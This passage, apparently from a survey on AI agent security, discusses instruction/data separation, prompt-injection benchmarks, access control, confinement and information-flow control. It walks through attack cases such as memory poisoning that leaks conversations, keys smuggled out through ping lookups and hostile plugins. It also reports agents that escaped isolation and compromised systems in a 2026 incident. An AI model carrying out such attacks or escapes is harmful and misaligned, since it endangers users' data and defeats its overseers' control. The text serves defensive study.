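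If the organiser of the Leeds conference writes "register through the attached form by Friday", a useful email assistant fills in the form. An assistant that treated every email as non-executable could report the deadline but could not fill in the form unless the user repeated the instruction.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to web pages, which often load code from other sites while they run. Browsers manage the danger by recording each script's source address and limiting what the script can access. Agents mostly lack both protections because they can't easily establish who wrote a sentence on a page or in a shared document. Whether an instruction found there is legitimate depends on its source and on how much it changes the task, and an agent can't determine either from the wording.

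### Words in pictures and speech

A vision-language model turns a picture into representations that it processes together with the typed request. If a user photographs the panel on a washing machine and asks how to start it, the model should rely on the words in the picture. Another photograph might include a poster with an instruction to forward the user's contacts, which the model should not obey. Labelling both pictures as data doesn't distinguish the two cases. Extracting the words first and passing them on as text doesn't either, because the model still has to separate instructions from data within that text.

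Separating instructions from data is even harder in screenshots, because a single image can contain the user's own document, an application's buttons and a stranger's advertisement. The operating system tracks which program drew each part, but an agent that receives only the image does not have that information.

A microphone may record the owner, a visitor and a television together. A transcript doesn't show who said what unless the software also identifies the speakers, and voice cloning makes that identification unreliable. Models would probably also misidentify the source of spoken words by relying on how they sound, but Ye and colleagues' evidence for role confusion comes from text.

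### Measuring separation

Zverev and colleagues, whose emails from Daniel appeared above, also proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. They treat the model $g$ as a function with two arguments, one for instructions and one for data. Given a task $s$, some data $d$ and an extra instruction $x$, called a probe, the separation score is

$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big).$$

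Here $p$ is the distribution of test cases, $+$ joins two pieces of text, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between two distributions of outputs. The formula compares the model's outputs when the probe is in the data with its outputs when the probe is in the instructions. A model that merely joined its two arguments would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute this directly, because there are too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes whose answers contain a word that is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one test, the task is to judge whether a comment about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the probe. The practical score considers only the cases where the word appears when the probe is in the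 instructions. It is the share of those cases where the word doesn't appear when the same probe is in the data. A second score, utility, is the share of probes the model answers when they are in the instructions.

They ran 9,160 such tests on nine models from 2023 and 2024, using the system prompt for instructions and the user's message for data. Without special measures, separation ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3 to 73.2% for Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6%. Zverev and colleagues suggest that weaker models may separate better only because they struggle to do two things at once. For the seven open models, they also tried three remedies, with these average results:

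| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best hand-written prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompt found by automated search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training (fine-tuning) | 95.5% | 50.0% |

On average, further training nearly solved the problem, but it made some models much less useful. Llama-2's separation rose from 44.3% to 93.3% while its utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. Only GPT-4 avoided this trade-off, reaching 95.3% separation and 96.6% utility with a better prompt. Its scores may be inflated because it helped write the test questions. It still followed hundreds of probes it had been told to treat as data.

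Chat models learn to answer users, so a model that answers a question in the user's message is arguably doing its job, even though this lowers its score. The probes are also harmless and not designed to deceive, so a high score is not evidence that a model can resist an attacker.

### Training models to respect the boundary

Later work tried to teach models to distinguish instructions from data without making them less useful. StruQ, one of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' tests, trains a model to follow only the instructions inside a block enclosed by special tokens. This resembles a prepared statement in a database query, because the application decides which text goes into which slot. However, StruQ relies on the model's training to keep the slots separate, whereas a database enforces the separation in its parser.

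An instruction hierarchy ranks sources of input instead of dividing them into instructions and data. The model is trained to give higher-ranked sources priority, with plain data at the bottom. This suits an assistant that serves both a developer and a user, since a user's request can count as an instruction unless it conflicts with the developer's. But the hierarchy doesn't specify which requests in a document the user would want the model to follow.

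*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier test results for both methods. Existing attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, which uses an instruction hierarchy, 68% and 75% of the time on two benchmarks. Attacks designed against StruQ succeeded almost every time on one of these benchmarks and at least 80% of the time on the other.

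A more structural approach, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), changes the model's first layer to give every token two representations. A token in the instructions keeps its usual list of numbers, while the same token in the data has its numbers rotated, so that each pair $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The model therefore receives different numbers for the word "send" depending on whether the application put it in the instructions or the data. An outsider can't forge this difference with typed text, because the software applies the rotation according to where the text came from.

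ASIDE raised separation by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over otherwise similar models that used special tokens and a warning, with little change in utility. The models also resisted prompt injection better, although their training included no attacks. On one benchmark of attacks hidden in text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on another it was still 28.1%, down from 45.6%. Unlike a marker in the prompt, ASIDE gives the model reliable information about the source of each token, but nothing forces the later layers to use it. The method also requires the application to designate in advance which inputs are data, as an email client does if it treats all mail as data.

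### Injection rates in 2026

Commercial developers publish injection rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
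| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks chosen to work widely. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes, after Claude models had come close to the maximum score on an older benchmark. The differences in scores are large, but Anthropic, which makes the best-scoring models, helped design the test. A new attack designed for Opus 5 might also succeed more often than these general-purpose ones.

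On a single attempt, the success rate was 0.2% against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3.0% and 7.2% of the time, respectively. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that successes cluster in certain scenarios while others resist repeated attempts. Persistence can still be dangerous. In an earlier test that Narisetty and colleagues cite, an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in a coding environment rose from 4.7% on the first attempt to 63.0% within a hundred attempts.

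Attack success rates also varied by an order of magnitude between settings. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% once Anthropic added safeguards around the model. The model did worse in a web browser, where professional attackers tested it in 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of training.

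The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. This is a striking improvement, but the result comes from Anthropic's own software, where protections outside the model may have helped. If the scenarios were random trials, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

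OpenAI is more cautious. According to The Decoder, it conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* found that GPT-5.6 made progress against injection by users, but concluded from the indirect-injection results that an agent's security still depends on the permissions and controls around it.

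### How far the comparison with SQL holds

Security specialists disagree about whether SQL injection is a good guide to prompt injection. In the NCSC post, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix, which he thinks may never exist. He prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model, he says, they can only limit how often the trick works and how much harm it does.

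He advises using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do, logging its tool calls, and distrusting any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to avoid using a language model for the task. He also finds the history of SQL injection worrying, because attacks peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on databases but few had protected them.

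Narisetty and colleagues take the other side and describe prompt injection as the latest case of an old class of flaw, in which control and data share a channel. They compare it to buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text runs as code on a web page. They also mention old telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could forge them. The older software flaws were fixed by structural changes, after attempts to recognise hostile input had failed. Natural language has no grammar that would allow the same change inside the model, so they conclude that ordinary code outside it must control which actions are permitted.

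Both sides accept that current models can't reliably separate instructions from data, and both want deterministic checks on actions. The comparison with SQL injection identifies the cause correctly but is misleading about the fix. A prepared statement stops the database from treating data as instructions, whereas a check on the assistant's outgoing mail doesn't stop the model from doing so. A hostile email could still make the model write a misleading summary, which involves no action to block.

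*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also cites NX bits and prepared statements as precedents, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model. The falling attack success rates in system cards show that such defences can make successful attacks much rarer, but don't refute this conjecture. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls the comparison "partially correct but materially incomplete" because, even if no agent could be tricked, someone would still have to decide whether a user may see a report that an agent has compiled from several restricted sources.

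### False data without a foreign instruction

Suppose a model never obeyed an instruction from the wrong source. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, show that an attacker could still control what an agent does. When the email assistant fetches a message, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the body. Choi and colleagues call the first kind of data trusted, $D_T$, and the second untrusted, $D_U$. In ordinary prompt injection, the model treats the attacker's text $D_A$ as part of its instructions $I$:

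$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U)).$$

The symbol $\|$ means that one text is embedded in another. In agent data injection, the model instead treats the attacker's text as trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U)).$$

An AI assistant might misread part of a stranger's message as a separate message from the user's manager. If the user has asked it to send the manager whatever she requests, it will follow the stranger's request as if it were hers. Choi and colleagues demonstrated similar attacks on several commercial agents. Coding agents ran a stranger's command because they mistook it for advice from the project's maintainer. They asked for the user's approval first, but their explanations also attributed the command to the maintainer.

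In a simulated office and banking environment, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded against an agent built on GPT-5.2, compared with only 0.2% of 935 instruction injections. A detector trained on prompt injection caught 326 of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks. Another defence checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, but 45.4% of the data attacks still succeeded because the actions did match. Adding unpredictable codes to the names of data fields lowered the success rate of data attacks to 28.7% with little downside. Only strict tracking of where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

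The 0.2% figure also depends heavily on the test. On the newer benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.5, a later model from the same developer, succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. Choi and colleagues tested agents with only one model and assumed that attackers know how an agent formats its data, so the 49.1% may not apply to other systems either.

An ordinary parser would not make the assistant's mistake about the manager, because it detects exactly where the body of a message ends. Code that read the sender's address directly could therefore prevent that attack, but not simpler lies. Choi and colleagues mention separate research in which applicants hide invented experience in their CVs to influence an automated screener. Similarly, if the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's invoice, a fraudster can send a convincing invoice with a different account number, and the assistant may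 pay it even though it contains no instructions and is correctly labelled as untrusted. A prepared statement will also store a false surname, but the database doesn't use that surname to decide whom to pay.

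## Access control and confinement when the program chooses its own steps

A hostile message can lead an email assistant to request almost any action its tools allow, such as forwarding a file or paying an invoice. But the request goes to ordinary code, which can either carry it out or reject it. Operating systems have long used the same arrangement to run untrusted programs. Access control is the theory of which requests a system should grant, and to whom.

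### The reference monitor and the confused deputy

A reference monitor is a component that checks every security-relevant request against the policy before the system carries it out. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three requirements for it:

1. The system always invokes it, so no request can get round it.
2. It is tamperproof, so the programs it controls can't alter it.
3. It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

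A phone's operating system controls apps' access to the camera. An app may contain any code at all, but it can reach the camera only through the operating system, which checks whether the user has given permission.

The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. It includes the reference monitor, the hardware and operating system beneath it, and the stored policy. A flaw in any of these can defeat the policy, so designers try to keep the TCB small.

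*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One is complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. This is Anderson's first requirement, stated as a rule for designers, and the commentary *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* calls it the core of access control today. Another principle is least privilege, which the paper applies to both users and programs.

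A program can satisfy both principles and still become a confused deputy, using its own authority for someone who lacks it. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file, where it records charges. A user who has no access to that file tells the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name. The reference monitor allows the write because the compiler has permission, and the output overwrites the charges.

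One remedy is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability, an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. If the compiler required users to supply a ticket for the output file, this user wouldn't have one. Capabilities help less with an email assistant. A stranger who wants its user's mail doesn't need a ticket, because the assistant already holds the user's tickets and decides how to use them after reading text from both the user and the stranger.

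### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this theory to agents. Its argument rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can rely on the model to behave. Attackers got past the defences built into image classifiers and later past those built into language models.
2. An agent affects protected resources only at its action boundary, meaning the interfaces through which it reads files, runs commands, uses the network and changes stored data.
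3. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can widen it.
4. A reference monitor outside the model checks every action at this boundary before it happens, and the rest of the TCB also works.

If all four hold, the agent can't take a prohibited action, whether an attacker, a mistake or the model's own goals led it to try. An attempt the monitor blocks doesn't count as a security violation.

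The adaptive attacks described earlier support the first premise well. It is also cautious, because if the model behaves well, the monitor has less to block. The second premise limits the conclusion to actions, so the conclusion does not cover misleading summaries.

Some evidence supports the fourth premise. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the software that surrounds agents. One presents the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against fixed rules before it runs. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, assuming nobody had compromised the checking software.

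Checks that rely on a model's judgement have done much worse. Tallam cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On deliberately ambiguous cases, the system missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the system's classifier because the agent made those changes by editing files. A better classifier could lower the miss rate, but the unchecked file edits are a failure of complete mediation.

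Engineers also have to place the monitor where it sees requests that a policy can usefully describe. An agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and nobody can write a sensible policy about clicking at particular coordinates. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. Rules can describe these messages, and the agent can't make a purchase or delete a file on a site without the browser sending one.

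### Eleven attacks on working agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its position with eleven attacks on commercial products and other tools, and identifies which of five security principles each attack violated. Two of the principles are least privilege and complete mediation. The others are tamper resistance, which protects the trusted computing base (TCB) from changes by an attacker; secure information flow, which keeps sensitive data from reaching untrusted places; and the "human weak link" principle, which says that designers should allow for people who misread prompts or set policies badly.

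All eleven attacks violated secure information flow. The table lists the other principles involved.

| Target | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A hidden prompt made it encode private data in a link, which the user clicked | least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (exposed ports) | A web page made the coding agent put its whole file system online | least privilege |
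| ChatGPT memory | A planted memory sent later conversations to an attacker | tamper resistance |
| Amp | The coding agent changed its own settings so that an attacker's commands would run | tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that stole the user's login token | complete mediation |
| Command-line tools ("Terminal DiLLMa") | Control codes in a model's output hijacked the user's terminal | complete mediation |
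| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal details from a logged-in site to an attacker's page | human weak link |
| Devin (secret leaks) | The agent sent stored secrets to an attacker's server | least privilege |
| Cursor | A malicious support ticket made the code editor leak credentials | least privilege |
| Claude Code | The agent leaked keys through a harmless-looking network command | least privilege |
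| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | A web page persuaded the agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal | least privilege, human weak link |

ChatGPT's memory feature stores information about a user for later conversations. In the attack on the macOS app, the attacker hid instructions in a document or website that ChatGPT read. The model followed them and saved the attacker's text as a memory. From then on, that text led the model to display an invisible image from the attacker's server in each conversation. The model put the user's conversation into the image's address, which the app sent to the server to load the image. Because the attacker's text was saved in memory, the leak continued after the user had left the original page.

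The paper finds three failures here. A third party could write to the memory store, which should have been a trusted record of the user's preferences. The app could contact any server, even when the user's request didn't require it. Nothing stopped information in a trusted store from flowing to an unknown server. A reference monitor could have refused to save memories that came from web pages or to load images from unapproved servers. Both rules are easy to enforce, but they would also block things users sometimes want, such as having ChatGPT remember something it has read or show useful images from other sites.

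The Claude Code attack got past a system that already asked for approval. Many commands that could send data to unknown servers needed the user's consent, but Anthropic had exempted `ping`, which tests whether a server responds. To find a server, `ping` looks up its name, and the agent put the stolen keys into that name. Lists of forbidden commands have similar gaps. Rashidi reports that in a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

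The eleven cases show that the old principles describe real failures in agents well, but they don't show how common each failure is. Ten of the attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who also co-wrote Christodorescu and colleagues' earlier report on the same cases. The labels also depend on judgement. The paper's table omits least privilege for the ChatGPT attack and two principles for Cursor, although its discussion names them. No one rebuilt the products with the proposed defences to see whether they would still be useful.

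### From a request to a list of permissions

Least privilege requires someone to know what a program's job is. An Android developer knows what an app is for, so they can choose its permissions from a fixed list and show them to the user at installation. An agent's developer does not know each job in advance, because the user describes it in ordinary language and may change it halfway through.

Suppose a user tells a travel assistant, "Book me five days in Paris in May, flights and a hotel, for under £900, and put it in my calendar." Someone has to turn this request into rules a program can check.

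| Words in the request | Possible permission | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "five days in Paris in May" | search for flights and hotels in Paris, with dates in May | whether the last day may fall in June |
| "flights and a hotel" | pay one airline and one hotel | which companies |
| "under £900" | make payments that total less than £900 | whether the total includes the airport train |
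| "put it in my calendar" | create one calendar entry | whether the assistant may read the calendar to find free days |

The rules must also allow access that the user never mentioned. The airline will need the traveller's full name, and the assistant may need to read a confirmation code that the hotel sends to the user's inbox. But the assistant has no reason to see the user's tax records or write to the user's contacts, so a least-privilege policy denies both.

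*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an assistant like this one. A compromised flight-search tool returns its results with an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker. A limit of £900 on the total doesn't stop this. A fixed list of approved airlines and hotels does, but it also rules out a small family hotel that nobody thought to add. The policy could instead be written after the search to allow only the chosen companies, but then text the attacker may have written would help decide whom the assistant can pay.

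The user could write the policy but probably wouldn't bother. A language model could write it in seconds, but the policy is part of the trusted computing base (TCB), so an error in it defeats every later check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that the request and the formal policy should agree about every action in every situation the agent could reach. It concedes that nobody can check this directly. Requests are ambiguous, and words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" have no definition in a formal policy language, so any automatic comparison of the request with the policy would be uncertain.

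Designers can have the system ask the user whenever there is doubt, but frequent prompts tire people and interrupt their work. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. Many people will choose unrestricted access. The attack on Cursor, for example, worked only if the developer had turned off confirmation for the ticketing tool or let the agent run automatically. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem in their principle of psychological acceptability, which requires protection to be easy to use.

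Even a good policy permits some unwanted actions. The travel assistant could use its calendar permission to add reminders nobody asked for. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but out-of-scope actions in up to 17.1% of cases, and notes that none of the access-control papers in the review address this problem.

### AgentSandbox and Progent

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentSandbox to give very little user data to the agent that communicates with outside services. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never contacts those services. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that lasts only for that task and receives only the data that a "data minimizer" selects as necessary. A firewall with fixed rules checks the messages between the temporary agent and outside services, and another filter checks the temporary agent's answers before the persistent agent uses them.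 If the minimizer withholds the user's social security number during a hotel booking, a malicious hotel site can't trick the temporary agent into revealing it.

They tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. These are the averages across the four areas:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
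|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 83.8% |
| Detector that halts the agent | 6.8% | 36.6% |
| Model chooses the tools beforehand | 8.9% | 71.2% |
| AgentSandbox | 4.3% | 82.0% |

The first attack figure is the average of the paper's results by area, although its text gives 58.84%. Choosing tools beforehand is a crude form of least privilege, and it stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. Restricting data and messages as well as tools seems to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. But all the results are for one fixed type of attack, and Nasr and colleagues' tests showed that such results may reveal little about an attacker who knows the defence. The rules for sharing data are prompts that the system refines by trial and error, so this part of the TCB depends on a model's judgement.

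*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the model. A language model proposes the policy, but ordinary code enforces it and controls changes to it. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing a payment only if the payee is a certain airline and the amount is at most £300. The system blocks any tool call that matches no rule.

The first policy comes from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything from outside. When new information arrives, the model may propose replacing the policy $P$ with a new one, $P'$. The change is a narrowing if

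$$\mathrm{Allowed}(P') \subseteq \mathrm{Allowed}(P),$$

meaning that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. A solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be true together, checks this. If the model lowers the payment limit from £300 to £250, the solver finds no newly permitted call, and the change takes effect automatically. If the model raises the limit to £400, a payment of £350 becomes possible for the first time, so the change needs approval. An attacker who completely controls the model's proposals still can't expand the agent's permissions without that approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

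Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% without protection to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained useful in both tests. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The undefended agents in the two studies had different attack rates on AgentDojo, so comparing 1.0% with 4.3% doesn't establish which system is safer.

The guarantee also depends on who approves each expansion. Shi and colleagues let an operator reject every expansion, approve every expansion or send each one to a person. Rejecting them all would prevent the travel assistant from paying a hotel it found during its search, and approving them all would remove the protection. Under the third option, a person has to decide whether an unfamiliar payee is the family hotel or a fraudster. A tired user should still find it easier to answer a few such questions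 than to approve every action.

Villa and colleagues raise two further objections to Progent. It checks only tool calls, so it does not cover attacks on the text an agent writes. Its guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when writing them. A solver can show that a new policy allows no more than the old one, but it cannot show that the old one was correct.

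### Whose authority an agent uses

Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for whoever receives an authorisation and is accountable for its use. When the travel assistant pays for a flight, the bank's records name the user. It is harder to say who is accountable when the assistant gives part of the work to another agent, such as one run by a hotel-booking company.

Tallam, who works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, asks whether the second agent, here the hotel agent, should act with the first agent's authority, its own, or neither. If it inherited all of the first agent's authority, it could read the user's calendar and pay the airline. If it used only its own, it might show the user information about other guests that the user has no right to see, making it a confused deputy. A safer rule is to allow only actions that the user's permissions and the hotel agent's permissions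 both cover and that this part of the task requires.

Digital tokens can enforce part of this rule. In a scheme Tallam describes, each agent in a chain adds a signed entry to a token, and each entry can only reduce the permissions passed on. The scheme's developer reports that checking a token takes 0.049 milliseconds and that the scheme rejected all 600 attacks in a test. But the assistant still has to decide which permissions the hotel agent needs, so the problem of translating a task into rules recurs at every handover.

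Permissions can also become outdated during a task. Suppose a company withdraws an agent's access, but the agent's token remains valid for another 30 seconds. At 20 calls per second, the agent could make 600 more calls, whereas a person clicking through a website might make five. Tallam cites a proposal to limit tokens by number of uses instead of time, so that working faster doesn't allow an agent more calls. PORTICO, one of the systems in Rashidi's review, withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of the task that needed it.

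Permissions that are each reasonable alone can be dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege misses such combinations because reviewers examine one permission at a time. Under least autonomy, reviewers also count what an agent could do through other agents it can influence, either by communicating with them directly or by writing to something they read.

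Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, divisions at depth 1 and departments below them. For two actions $a$ and $b$ on different resources, the distance is

$$d(a,b) = \max(F_a, F_b)\cdot 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and $F$ is a sensitivity rating between 1 and 2. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering belong to the same division, so $D = 1$. With a sensitivity of 1.75, two actions across those departments are $1.75 \times 2^{-3} \approx 0.22$ apart. Audit records and legal files share only the company as a whole, so $D = 0$ and the distance is about 0.88.

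A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent can reach two actions that are further apart than a set limit, either directly or through agents it influences. A limit of 0.5 would allow the first pair above and forbid the second.
- The policy explicitly permits each case in which one agent has significant influence over another.
- No agents can combine their roles to defeat an approval or connect parts of the company that the policy keeps separate.

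Parisel illustrates the third condition with two agents. One requests the release of a resource and writes the supporting evidence, and the other reads that evidence and decides. Both agents stay within their own limits, but the first can influence the approval of its own request. A review of each agent's permissions separately would miss this.

Unlike AgentSandbox and Progent, least autonomy is a way to analyse a design before anyone runs it, and Parisel provides a worked example but no measured results. The distance formula oddly puts reading a file and deleting it at distance 0. The analysis also ignores the order of events, and someone must supply an accurate map of the company, its approval rules and sensible limits. It is a useful checklist for finding risky combinations, but nobody has shown that it finds them reliably.

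### A program that looks for a way out

Saltzer and Schroeder define confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing the data. The theory already assumes that the program may be hostile, and an operating system has to handle any request from it safely. If a system meets Anderson's three requirements, an intelligent program can't escape any more easily than a simple one.

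Real systems rarely meet the requirements in full, so their security partly depends on nobody finding their flaws in time. An agent can read error messages, form a guess, write code to test it and try again, from inside the system meant to confine it. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, in which researchers introduced known types of weakness into containers, a common way to isolate programs. Capable models found and exploited these weaknesses. The test doesn't show that models can escape from a container with no known weakness, but many containers in ordinary use are badly set up.

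The threat model also has to include the agent itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's own agent is benign and that attackers control outside services or tools. The attacks in Progent's benchmarks also come from outsiders. Neither set of results is therefore evidence about an agent that looks for unintended shortcuts to finish its task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* covers this case, since it makes no assumption about why an agent attempts a prohibited action. It also warns that the model may attack the trusted computing base itself. A second language model is therefore a poor reference monitor, because the first model's output could manipulate it.

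An incident in July 2026 involved several of these problems. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents got around their isolation by using infrastructure shared between runs that were supposed to be separate. They compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to familiar failures. The designers had restricted the agents' direct connections but not the indirect route through a shared service, which could make requests for the agents and carry messages between runs.

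The paper concludes that the incident shows confinement has to cover the entire boundary, not that confinement is ineffective. This is fair but easy to argue, because anyone can describe an escape afterwards as a violation of some principle. It is harder to settle whether engineers can satisfy the principles in practice. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to verify, and a large general-purpose service is too big for that. The paper accepts that confinement is especially difficult to build and validate when it depends on such services.

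Software that extends an agent can enlarge the TCB in the same way. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and two related platforms, which run continuously on a user's computer with access to files and passwords. The study ran 406 attack tasks on 15 combinations of platform and model. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on platforms without extra protection, whichever model was used. These plugins run inside the software that controls the agent, with all its privileges, so even before the model makes any decision, they violate the requirement that a monitor be tamperproof.

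### What strict limits cost

Critics say strict limits on an agent remove the reason for having one. Zhu and colleagues' early doubts about access control were similar, and supporters of access control accept part of this criticism. Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that giving an agent enough access to do its job well conflicts with restricting it to the least it needs.

Niu and colleagues report that the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22% on SeClaw, a hardened version of OpenClaw. Part of the improvement came from removing features, including the ability of add-ons to install plugins. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to 22% on every platform, and hardening barely reduced it. Gemini 3.1 Pro became more vulnerable to two of the four types of attack. These results are some evidence that an operator could lose useful features without gaining much security.

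The AgentDojo results are more encouraging, since AgentSandbox lost less than two percentage points of ordinary performance. But benchmark tasks have clear goals and a known set of tools, which makes it easier to predict the permissions they need. A personal assistant that handles whatever its user asks for would probably lose more performance.

Some designers avoid part of this conflict by letting an agent act and making its actions reversible. Rashidi describes a sandbox that groups an agent's actions into units the system can undo, and a file system that holds changes for review and keeps earlier versions. The sandbox's developers report that, in their own tests, it undid every action it was meant to undo. This approach suits a coding agent, which can work freely on a copy of a project. The travel assistant could also rearrange a calendar under loose rules, but it needs a strict limit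 on payments, because restoring the user's files would not recover the money spent on a non-refundable flight.

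## Information-flow control when a model mixes its inputs

Access control decides whether a program may open a file, but it doesn't govern what the program does with the contents. The email assistant needs permission to read the user's mail and to send messages, and those two permissions are enough to leak the whole mailbox. Information-flow control tries to prevent such leaks. It labels data by secrecy or trustworthiness and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go.

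### Labels for secrecy and trust

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model of secrecy for the US military. Every file has a level, such as public or secret, and so does every running program. The model has two main rules:

- A program may not read data above its own level ("no read up").
- A program may not write to a place below its own level ("no write down").

The ban on writing data down to a lower security level protects against programs that an attacker has tampered with. A word processor may be allowed to open a secret file, but it must not be able to copy the file into a public folder.

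Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model reverses both rules. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself, because the data could corrupt its work, and it may not write to anything more trustworthy. Narisetty and colleagues describe a milder version that suits agents, in which a program may read untrustworthy data but its own trust level then drops to match. An assistant that opens a stranger's email would then no longer be allowed to make a payment.

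Dorothy Denning's more general scheme, published in 1976, can express rules for both secrecy and integrity. In her scheme, labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a "join", the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data may flow only towards labels that are equally or more restrictive. If a program computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y,$$

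where $\ell$ is a label and $\sqcup$ is the join. Combining secret with public data gives secret data, and combining trusted with untrusted data gives untrusted data.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of labels, one for integrity and one for secrecy. A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both.

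### Secrets that make no difference

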